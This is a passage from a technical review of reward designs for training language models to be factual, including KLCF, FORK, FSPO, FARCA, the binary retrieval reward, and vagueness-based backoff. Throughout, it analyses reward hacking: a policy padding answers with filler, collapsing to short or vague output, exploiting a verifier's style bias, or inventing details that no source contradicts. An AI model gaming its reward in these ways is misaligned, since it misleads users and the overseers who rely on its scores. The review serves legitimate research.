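These scores ignore any claim that isn't about an item on the list, so the policy could still invent other facts freely. A third score, $R_{\text{truth}}$, covers the whole answer. A reward model trained on the earlier verdicts estimates from memory how likely each claim is to be true, and $R_{\text{truth}}$ is the average. The best combination was

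$$R = \tfrac14 R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac14 R_{\text{precision}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{truth}},$$

plus a general-quality score with a weight of 0.1, and penalties of up to 1 each for excessive length and for the wrong format. Nothing needs searching during training, so with many requests running in parallel, scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore. The preparation took about 20 hours.

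For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, precision rose only from 0.685 to 0.704, while recall at 64 rose from 0.614 to 0.776. A judge preferred the new LongFact answers 94.6% of the time, but the comparison was with answers from a raw pretrained model, which are easy to beat.

With $R_{\text{truth}}$ alone, precision on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. With the checklist scores alone, recall rose slightly and precision fell to 0.424. Combining them raised precision to 0.552 and recall to 0.681.

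The need for the checklist is less clear. In experiments that started from a fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that combined FActScore with the number of claims. It reached an F1 of 0.685 on LongFact, against 0.692 for KLCF, and was slightly ahead on the hard FACTORY questions, at 0.247 against 0.242. KLCF did better on LongWiki (0.651 against 0.610) and in the judge's comparisons. Much of KLCF's advantage over rewarding precision alone seems to come from also rewarding the number of claims.

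The truth score also has a gap in how it handles unsupported specific details. Li and colleagues trained its reward model only on supported and contradicted claims, leaving out the kind that is hardest to check, those for which Wikipedia had too little information. These made up nearly a third of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims on the Wikipedia-based training questions. They would include the claim that Marrack became keeper in 1889 and any invented date that no article mentions. The reward model was right about 83% of the time on a test set that also left out such claims.

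*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) found a related problem in training customer-support agents to cover the facts in human operators' replies. Operators often know things the agent cannot look up. When the reward counted only operator claims supported by the agent's knowledge base or tools, the agent had less incentive to repeat unsupported ones, and hallucination fell.

### Counting only necessary claims

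FORK, a method from Ryu and colleagues, deals with filler directly. It starts from a rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. (*From Refuse to Richness* also builds a coverage rubric for each question.) Developers often reward an answer for the weighted share of the rubric it covers. This share measures recall, so the reward doesn't penalize errors or padding.

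FORK adds a precision score. A language model splits the answer into sentences and matches them with rubric items. Each item has one credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence is necessary ($N_i = 1$) if its total credit reaches a threshold chosen by the language model, which also decides whether the sentence is factually correct ($C_i = 1$). For $n$ sentences,

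$$\mathrm{Prec} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i, \qquad R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\mathrm{Prec}\cdot\mathrm{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Prec} + \mathrm{Rec}},$$

where $\mathrm{Rec}$ is the rubric coverage and a larger $\beta$ gives it more weight.

Suppose the rubric for Edith Marrack requires her birthplace and her rescue, and an answer has four correct sentences. One gives her birthplace and gets full credit. Two describe the rescue and get half credit each. The last is about how lighthouses warn ships of rocks, and gets no credit. With a threshold of 0.5, precision is 0.75, recall is 1, and the reward with $\beta = 1$ is 0.86. Deleting the lighthouse sentence raises the reward to 1. If each sentence were one claim, the same deletion would lower $F/(T+1)$ from 0.80 to 0.75.

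The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the final judge:

| Reward | Rubric recall | Precision | Win rate over the untrained model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage with rubrics updated during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
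| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The abstract reports an increase in win rate from 10.6% to 68.0%, where 10.6% is the win rate with the updated rubrics. Rewarding rubric coverage alone gave a win rate of 3.1%. Adding two general rubric items for necessity and correctness raised it only to 4.3%, so the improvement depends on judging sentences one at a time. Rewarding a judge's overall preference gave a win rate nearly as high as FORK's, but the answers covered less of the rubric.

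When Ryu and colleagues averaged precision and recall instead of taking their harmonic mean, recall fell from 32.5 to 26.2, because gains in precision could make up for missing content. A sum like the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has the same weakness, which is why an answer about immigration law could outscore one about Leon Wildes.

FORK is weaker as a check on evidence. The grader judges correctness without consulting any documents, so it can approve a plausible date it cannot check. Its verdicts on necessity also correlated only moderately (0.53) with those of stronger models. In the final evaluation, the trained model's factual correctness was similar to the untrained model's. FORK mostly prevented the harm that a coverage reward would have done, and cut padding. It also counts a useful fact as unnecessary if it isn't in the rubric.

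### Crediting individual reasoning steps

All these rewards give one score to the whole output, so a right final answer also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning that led to it. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, did not. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

Their method, FSPO, compares each of the $N$ reasoning sentences with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. A sentence scores $s_j = 1$ if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither. The reward adds the average to a point for a correct final answer:

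$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j.$$

GRPO then computes the advantage $A$ of the whole output as usual, but FSPO changes its sign where a sentence deserves different treatment. Every token in sentence $j$ gets

$$\hat{A}_j = \begin{cases} s_j\,|A| & \text{if } s_j \neq 0,\\ A & \text{if } s_j = 0. \end{cases}$$

If an output does well overall and has an advantage of $A = 0.8$, a sentence in it that the passages contradict still gets −0.8. A supported sentence gets +0.8 even when $A = -0.8$. A sentence that the passages neither support nor contradict keeps the advantage of the whole output, so an invented date that the passages don't mention is still reinforced when the final answer is right.

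Li and Ng trained on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 questions that require several facts. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%. It also raised the model's accuracy on HaluEval-QA, which asks a model to decide which of two answers is correct, from 48.0% to 83.0%. In a separate test on HaluEval-QA, FSPO also beat GRPO, both with an answer-only reward and with the combined reward but no sign changes, so using sign changes to direct the credit did help there. None of the benchmarks counts invented details in long answers.

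A sentence can itself mix true and false claims, such as Marrack's correct birthplace and the wrong number of sailors. Xie and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o split the reasoning into single facts and record which words state each one. A verifier gives each fact a score $r$ between −1 and 1. To estimate how far to trust that score, FARCA removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and runs the verifier again. If the score changes by $\Delta$, the weight on the verdict is

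$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right),$$

and the words that state the fact get the advantage

$$\hat{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

Words that belong to several facts get the average across those facts. The reward for the whole output is the sum of a format score, an answer score and the average $wr$ of its facts.

For example, an output with a wrong final answer and $A = -0.8$ might contain a fact with $r = 0.9$. If removing the key sentence cuts the score to −0.4, $w$ is almost 1 and the fact's words get about +0.72. If removing it changes nothing, $w$ is 0.31 and they get −0.33. In that case, the verifier may have approved the fact because it sounded familiar, so FARCA gives the approval little weight. In a pilot study with human labels, three different verifiers were more accurate on facts where removing the key evidence changed the score more.

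Training with FARCA raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average score on four hallucination benchmarks from 17.9 to 25.4. Plain GRPO, trained on the same questions with no factual reward, reached 23.2, so most of the improvement came without fact-checking. Crediting whole sentences instead of single facts reduced FARCA's average by about one point, as did trusting every verdict equally. FARCA also beat plain GRPO by 10 points on a maths benchmark. The maths problems in training carried no factual reward, so some other difference between the runs may be involved.

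Xie and colleagues' results also cast doubt on FSPO. In their tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, FSPO scored below plain GRPO in 14 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight on hallucination. FSPO was a rival to their own method, and they used smaller models than Li and Ng, but they trained on the same kind of data. Wang and colleagues also had mixed results when they checked every claim in the reasoning. Accuracy improved on questions about a supplied document but fell on LongFact, possibly because the verifier treated tentative ideas as false claims even though the model later corrected them.

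FARCA's weighting is also least effective against detail that the evidence doesn't mention. If no passage mentions when Marrack became keeper, the verifier can give an invented year a score of −0.9, but removing a sentence from the passages won't change that score, so the weight is only 0.31. In an output with $A = 0.8$, the invented year still gets an advantage of about +0.33, so training makes the model more likely to generate it.

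## Rewards that reject an answer containing any contradicted claim

Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward scores an answer 0 unless the verifier finds support for every claim. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, which scores an answer 0 if a source contradicts anything in it and 1 otherwise.

The researchers saved the evidence before training. They took fact-seeking prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, they ran a Google search based on the reply in WildChat and saved up to ten web pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search finds the eight passages in the saved pages that best match the policy's new answer. Qwen3-32B then reads the question, the whole answer and the passages, and gives one verdict. Scoring is two to four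 times as fast as with VeriScore because the method doesn't split the answer into claims.

Under the verifier's instructions, omissions are not errors. An answer that includes information the passages don't mention can still score 1, as long as the passages don't contradict it. "I don't know" also scores 1, because it makes no claim that they could contradict.

### Why an extra claim never raises the reward

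Suppose each claim independently has probability $p$ of being free of contradiction. An answer with $n$ claims then has an expected reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is 0.59 for five claims and 0.12 for twenty. Each added claim multiplies the expected reward by its chance of passing, so even a claim that is certain to pass can't raise it. This removes the incentive to add filler, which undermined the rewards based on factual precision, because twenty true sentences about immigration law can't make up for one contradicted claim about Leon Wildes. It also means the model gains no reward for adding a useful fact.

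Doubtful claims lower the expected reward much more than safe ones do. If a biography has eight claims that each have a 99% chance of passing and two that each have a 50% chance, its expected reward is 0.23. Dropping the two doubtful claims raises it to 0.92, and also dropping two safe ones raises it only to 0.94. A policy that can distinguish its doubtful claims from its safe ones can therefore get nearly all of the available reward and keep most of its detail. Even a policy that can't distinguish them can raise its reward by writing less.

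Within the training objective, only the KL penalty counteracts this. In the formula for the best policy, a reward of 0 or 1 multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so their relative probabilities don't change. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues present a similar theoretical result that training makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of answers without them.

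That result doesn't guarantee that answers will stay the same length. Suppose the starting model writes five claims half the time and twenty claims the other half, again with $p = 0.9$. The short answers pass much more often, so they make up 83% of the passing answers, and the best policy writes them about 83% of the time.

If the policy can control only the length of its answers, the KL penalty does little to restrain it. If the starting model wrote the five-claim version only once in a million attempts, a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of about 13.8. At $\beta = 0.001$, that would mean a penalty of 0.014, while the expected reward would rise by 0.47. The claim in the conference version's lay summary that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers" is too strong.

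### Results on Qwen3-8B

Chen and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and compared the binary reward with four other kinds of training. For supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they ranked sampled answers by the share of claims with support. In the other two, GRPO used either a general judge's rating of quality from 0 to 10 or a VeriScore reward. The results for the larger model were:

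| Training | Long answers: claims without support (%) | Short answers: wrong (%) | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other subjects, often obscure ones. The short ones come from PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. In both, the prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, correcting for length.

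Training with the general judge's reward raised hallucination in long answers by 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.9 for Qwen3-4B. This supports the suspicion that rewarding apparent quality encourages unsupported detail, though the effect is small and the share of wrong short answers fell slightly. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

On long answers, the binary reward's advantage over VeriScore comes almost entirely from biographies, where 45.8% of claims lacked support after training with the binary reward, compared with 51.7% with VeriScore. On the other long-answer test, the two were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The gap was wider for Qwen3-4B, which averaged 37.7% with the binary reward and 46.9% with VeriScore.

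The most striking difference is on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points and the binary model lost 0.8. Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of baseline, since the VeriScore reward seems to have been only the share of supported claims, without a bonus for relevance. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, adding that bonus raised the win rate by almost 11 points.

Early stopping also complicates the comparison. Chen and colleagues used the same tests of general ability to decide when to stop training and to show that the model had kept its abilities. The VeriScore run stopped after 1,000 steps, while the others typically ran for 2,000. By then, the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score had fallen by 23%, well past the 10% limit. An earlier checkpoint might have kept more of its quality but reduced hallucination less. On Qwen3-4B, the VeriScore model lost only 3.3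 points.

### Which claims the model dropped

The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four supported ones would have remained. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, but the judge preferred them about as often as before (59.4% and 59.3%), even without the correction for length. These results fit a policy that mostly omits low-confidence claims.

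On short-answer questions, the model had rarely abstained before, but it learned to do so on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. When it did attempt a PopQA question, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA, its accuracy on attempted questions was 60.9%, up from 49.4%.

These abstentions were selective, but they also replaced some correct answers. Correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% of all PopQA questions and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA, as calculated from the published percentages. On GPQA, roughly 83% of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers, compared with about 51% if the model had abstained at random. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both tests, so the model had not forgotten the answers it withheld.

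Other researchers found much smaller gains in long answers. Amatya and colleagues' retraining study did not include this method, but *Only Say What You Know* trained four models with the binary reward as a baseline for a different technique. It scored them by F1@K:

| Model | Before training | Binary reward | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
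| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

Only the Llama model improved much, and the two rewards were never more than a point apart. The biography score for Qwen3-8B went from 39.9 to 40.1. That is hard to reconcile with the original counts, where a change from 8.8 supported claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 would raise F1 from about 45 to 76 with $K = 9$. Different training settings may explain the gap, and researchers have little reason to tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. Still, the selective cut may not happen every time a developer uses this reward.

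### A weak penalty and three other designs

Chen and colleagues observed the collapse that the $p^n$ calculation predicts. In one test with $\beta = 0.001$, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers that contained few errors but did worse on AlpacaEval. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The test probably used Qwen3-4B, because the researchers chose 0.003 for that model's main run and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B's. The right setting apparently depends on the model.

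The researchers also tried three variations on the reward, one of which gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5. The policy remained sensitive to style and the quality of its answers fell. At that threshold, an answer with ten supported claims and nine unsupported ones passes, and a few filler claims can help a worse answer pass.

Another variation rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. This makes the reward less dependent on good search results, because irrelevant documents contradict nothing and every answer then scores the same. But the policy learned to add true statements that were less relevant to the question. For example, an answer with one contradicted claim out of two scores 0.5, and adding eight uncontradicted claims raises its score to 0.9, while the binary reward gives both versions zero.

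In the last variation, the same verifier read the whole answer and rated its accuracy from 0 to 10. The policy then exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward works because it combines a judgment of the whole answer with a yes-or-no score. None of the three variations required support for every claim, so they don't show the effect of accepting details that the evidence doesn't mention.

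### Inventions that no document mentions

With the two pages about Edith Marrack as evidence, a biography that says she rescued six sailors gets 0 because the pages contradict that claim, but one that invents a name for her boat can get full marks. The reward directly discourages unsupported details only when a document contradicts them.

The way the researchers saved the pages makes such gaps more likely. They searched with another model's reply, so the pages may not cover a detail that appears only in the policy's answer. They also dropped prompts with fewer than three pages, and many of these prompts probably concerned obscure subjects, about which models invent the most.

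However, a stricter rule that required every claim to be supported would reject almost every answer. In Song and colleagues' comparison, search results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. If claims are treated as independent, an answer with ten of them would pass the contradiction test about 75% of the time and the full-support test about 0.3% of the time. With eight answers per question, about 98% of groups would contain no answer that passed the full-support test, and GRPO would get almost no training signal from those groups. The contradiction test gives a usable signal, but an answer that passed it would contain, on average, about four claims that the search results neither supported nor contradicted.

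In principle, a policy could learn to make up claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. That would be difficult here, because the policy answers from memory and never sees the saved pages. It can more easily learn to leave out whatever it is unsure of, which removes some of these made-up claims along with the contradicted ones. The risk is greater if the policy learns which subjects or kinds of detail are the ones where made-up claims are rarely caught.

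The paper's evaluation is stricter than the reward, so it would partly reveal a shift from contradicted inventions to ones that no passage mentions. GPT-4.1-mini labels each claim in a long answer as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and Chen and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of claims not labelled supported. An invented date that no passage mentions therefore counts against the model. The rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which would not have happened if the policy had merely swapped one kind of invention for the other.

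But the published rate combines contradicted and inconclusive claims. After training, the average biography still contained about five unsupported claims, which could be errors that the verifier missed or details that the documents didn't mention. A better verifier would catch more of the errors, but it couldn't remove the unmentioned details, because this reward penalizes only contradictions. The evaluation already labels contradicted and inconclusive claims separately, so reporting both rates before and after training would show how much the reward also reduces inconclusive claims.

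### Requiring support for every sentence

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) tested the stricter rule. Its FACT-ONLY reward gives 1 only if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted, so a single date that the evidence doesn't mention fails the whole answer. Half the training prompts came with a document. For the other half, the judge could rely on its own knowledge, so some plausible inventions could pass. Language models also wrote a checklist for each question of the information a good answer should contain.

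These are the results on FACTS Grounding, a test in which every question comes with a document, averaged over two judges:

| Model | Answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentence | Checklist covered | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 37% | 62% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after | 76% | 42% | 7.4 |

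Both models became much more likely to write a fully supported answer, but they left out much relevant information. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge. Adding small rewards for detail and relevance brought Qwen3-4B back to 8.9 factual sentences per answer, but coverage recovered only to 55% and the share of fully supported answers fell to 71%.

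The strict reward also hurt performance on tasks that have little to do with sources. In creative writing, Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed reference model fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. With Chen and colleagues' lenient reward, Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 41.7 to 43.0. The two studies used different prompts, tests and stopping rules, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole difference.

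## Scoring how specific a claim may be, and when to abstain

Most of the rewards described so far give a supported claim the same credit however vague it is, so "the 1880s" earns as much as "1887" and is less likely to be wrong. A reward meant to keep answers precise has to give vaguer claims less credit, and it also has to assign a score to abstaining.

### Why right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing

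Suppose a model can only answer or abstain, and gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores 0, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. A search engine doesn't change this, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring.

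They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The expected score of answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. Some national exams use or have used similar deductions. If the threshold is not stated, a cautious model and a bold one will each do better under different penalties, and neither is best overall.

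Kalai and colleagues argue this from incentives and did not train a model to test it. Their argument fits the behaviour of models trained with the binary reward, which learned to abstain when abstaining scored as well as a correct answer. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" leave out other responses, such as omitting a doubtful detail.

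### Precise, vague or silent

Huang and colleagues allow each claim to be stated precisely, stated more vaguely, or omitted. Their utility function gives a supported claim 1 point if it is precise and 0.6 if it is vague. An omitted claim gets 0, and an unsupported claim gets −1, whether it is precise or vague.

Suppose a draft says that Edith Marrack retired in 1911, and the vaguer version is that she retired in the 1910s. Let $p$ be the probability that the evidence supports the year, and $q$ the probability that it supports the decade. The expected scores are

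$$\text{precise: } 2p - 1, \qquad \text{vague: } 1.6q - 1, \qquad \text{silent: } 0.$$

Comparing them shows that the precise claim is best if $p$ is above both 0.5 and $0.8q$. Otherwise, the vague claim is better than silence if $q$ is above 0.625.

If $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.95$, the year has an expected score of 0.20 and the decade 0.52, so the model should give the decade. If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is unchanged, the year's expected score rises to 0.60 and the model should give the year, despite a one-in-five chance that the evidence doesn't support it.

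That is a fairly high tolerance for unsupported detail, and it comes from setting the penalty at only 1 point. For a general penalty $L$ and a weight $\gamma$ on vague claims, the precise version beats the vague one when

$$p > \frac{\gamma + L}{1 + L}\,q.$$

Raising the penalty to 3 points, the value Kalai and colleagues give for a threshold of 0.75, changes the factor from 0.8 to 0.9. In the second example, the year would then score 0.20 and the decade 0.42, so the model should give the decade instead of the year.

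### What backoff added on 11,705 claims

Huang and colleagues use this utility to evaluate a method they call compositional selective specificity, which edits finished answers without training a model. A program splits an answer into claims, writes one vaguer version of each claim, and estimates how well the evidence supports each version. It keeps the precise claim if its support score clears one threshold, uses the vaguer version if that version's score clears another, and otherwise deletes the claim.

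The support scores are not reliable probabilities, so the program does not apply the rules above directly. In the calibrated version, the researchers try many pairs of thresholds on held-out answers. They discard pairs that might let through more than 10% unsupported claims and choose the remaining pair with the highest utility.

The main test used the 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. Retained specificity is the average weight of these claims, with 1 for a precise claim, 0.6 for a vague one and 0 for a deleted one. The approximate counts follow from the published totals and retention scores.

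| Treatment of the drafts | Precise claims | Vague claims | Precision | Retained specificity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,705 | 0 | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Abstain on whole answers | 7,365 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0 | 98.8% | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Back off, fixed thresholds | about 8,840 | about 2,110 | 99.3% | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Back off, calibrated thresholds | about 10,820 | about 260 | 98.7% | 0.938 | 0.913 |
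| Back off, perfect knowledge of support | about 10,800 | about 250 | 100% | 0.936 | 0.936 |

Calibrated backoff raised utility from 0.846 to 0.913, but deletion alone reached 0.902. The two methods kept almost the same number of precise claims, so the remaining gain of 0.011 comes from about 260 vague claims.

The last row shows why the gain is so small. Only about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported original claims had a vaguer version that the evidence supported, and the rest had to be deleted. Perfect deletion would have scored 0.923, so backoff could have added at most 0.013 on these drafts. It might add more with several vaguer versions to choose from, or with drafts from a model that makes more mistakes.

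### When vagueness is the hack

Almost any false claim becomes true if it is made vague enough, so a model could reach high precision by saying very little. Backoff would then be another form of reward hacking. Huang and colleagues warn that developers could use it to make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone".

The fixed-threshold version shows how precision can mislead. Its precision of 99.3% is the highest of any method in the table that could be used in practice. But it lost more specificity than necessary, making about 2,110 claims vaguer when, with perfect knowledge, only about 250 would have needed it. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting precision and retained specificity together, along with a third score that counts only supported content. On that score, the calibrated version gets 0.926, slightly above the original drafts' 0.923, while the fixed-threshold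 version gets 0.858.

Combining these measures into a single utility requires a weight for vague claims, γ, which the researchers set at 0.6. Recalculating the published results for other weights gives the fixed-threshold version a utility of about $0.746 + 0.177\gamma$. At a weight of 0.5, it scores 0.834, worse than the unedited drafts. It breaks even with them at about 0.57, is slightly better at 0.6, and beats deletion at 0.9. The calibrated version's utility depends much less on the weight because it made so few claims vague, and it beats deletion at any weight above about 0.1.

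A fixed weight would be riskier as a training reward. An answer whose claims were all vague and supported would have a utility of 0.6. An answer whose claims are all specific scores $2P - 1$, where $P$ is its precision, so making every claim vague would raise the score whenever precision was below 80%. In *Only Say What You Know*, the untrained Qwen3-8B had a precision of 31% on biographies. The incentive to be vague would therefore be strongest for the models and subjects with the most fabrication.

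With the fixed weight, the policy can also score higher by being even less specific than the decade. "Marrack retired in the 1910s" has an expected score of 0.52 if it has a 95% chance of being supported, while "Marrack retired at some point" scores 0.60 if it is certain to be supported.

### Measuring how much a claim tells the reader

The obvious remedy is to give less credit to vaguer claims. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If $N$ is the number of people in a database and $n$ is the number who fit the description, the information in the claim is

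$$I = 1 - \frac{\log n}{\log N}.$$

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0.

By this measure, "England" retains about 70% of the information in "London", which is more than Huang and colleagues' 0.6 and enough to reverse the result of the second worked example. If the chance of support is 0.8 for London and 0.95 for England, a weight of 0.7 makes England the slightly better choice, with a score of about 0.615 against 0.600. But the measure doesn't account for what the user wanted to know, and someone who asked for the city learns little from "England".

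Goren and colleagues use this measure only for evaluation. Their method, Selective Abstraction, also edits finished answers without training the model. The model outputs a confidence score for each claim and writes increasingly vague versions of the doubtful ones, with leaving the claim out as the last option. It keeps the most specific version that clears a confidence threshold, then combines the results into a new text.

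The researchers tested five models on biographies and LongFact questions. They varied the threshold and plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept. A smaller area under the curve means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. Abstraction produced a smaller area than deleting doubtful claims did, by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

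The edited GPT-5.2 answers, however, did worst in a test of usefulness. A language model compared 100 edited answers with their originals, without being told which was which, and the majority of three verdicts decided each pair. It preferred the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, it preferred the original in 12 pairs and the edited version in 3. In many of those 12, both answers were about equally correct and the original had more detail. For gpt-oss-120b, which made many more errors, it preferred the edited version in 18 pairs and the original in none. There were only 20 pairs per model, but the pattern makes sense because making claims vaguer helps most when many of them are wrong. A human who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

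A high threshold can also leave an answer with almost no content. In an example about a friend who has gone quiet after a disagreement, the answer at a threshold of 75 was "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion." At 90, the answer was that the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state".

### Training a model to back off

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, trained a model to choose how specific its claims should be. To make the training data, they sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B and grouped those with the same meaning. They then built a set of answers, starting with the most common one and adding the others in order of similarity to it. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, for example, 2019 joins the set before 2016. At each step, GPT-4o wrote a claim that covered the answers in the set but not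 the rest.

The researchers then used questions with known answers to find how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy. A statistical test guarantees this accuracy with high probability for new questions of the same kind. On held-out questions from two datasets, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range.

The guarantee covers accuracy but not usefulness, because the grader had instructions not to penalise vagueness. Jiang and colleagues say their approach lets a small model beat GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% on one of the datasets. But they compare the small model's deliberately vague answers with GPT-4o's score for answers at the requested level of detail.

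They used 3,770 of the rewritten claims to fine-tune Llama-3-8B to rewrite a claim to a requested level of confidence. They trained another version with DPO, using the rewrite that matched the requested level as the preferred one. In principle, this discourages rewrites that are too vague as well as ones that are too specific. Both versions matched the requested level better than the untrained model when rewriting claims from biographies. On a related task, the untrained model often just replaced names with "someone" or "something".

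The trained rewriter left the founding date of the United States unchanged at the three confidence levels shown in the paper. When asked to be somewhat confident, it shortened the birth date of a man named Miguel Díaz from 8 May 1994 to 1994. When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was born on a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate". This gives no information about when he was born, and a verifier would have trouble contradicting it.

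*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the share of facts that must be correct, but it trains the model to leave out doubtful facts instead of making them vaguer. Mistral-7B wrote biographies and gave its confidence in each fact. The researchers deleted the facts it was least confident about until Wikipedia supported the target share of those left, then fine-tuned the model on the edited biographies.

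| Biographies that met the requested target | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but the model still missed the target at least three quarters of the time. It met the strictest target more often than the easiest one. Since a biography with no errors also meets the 80% target, a user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%.

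### Labelling doubtful reasoning before answering

Unlike those two methods, *Only Say What You Know* trains a model to judge each point while it works out an answer, using a method called calibration-aware generation. The researchers check each step of a model's reasoning with VeriScore and label a step reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, softening or omitting whatever depends on unreliable steps. Fine-tuning on 5,000 such examples teaches the model to label its own reasoning and write the more cautious answer without looking anything up.

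The paper justifies the cut-off with the same reasoning as Kalai and colleagues' penalty. If a correct statement gains $u_1$ and an error loses $u_2$, the model should make the statement only when its probability of being correct is at least

$$\frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_2}.$$

When the reward for a correct claim equals the penalty for an error, the cut-off is 0.5, as in Huang and colleagues' rule for choosing between making a precise claim and abstaining. The best cut-offs in the experiments were 0.4 to 0.5, which correspond to a penalty of between two thirds of a point and one point per error. The researchers chose among cut-offs by F1@K, so the result depends on how that metric values detail, and readers may value it differently.

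This paper is the source of the earlier comparison of the VeriScore and binary rewards, in which neither improved the Qwen3 models' F1 scores much. The table splits those scores into precision and recall and adds the new method. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
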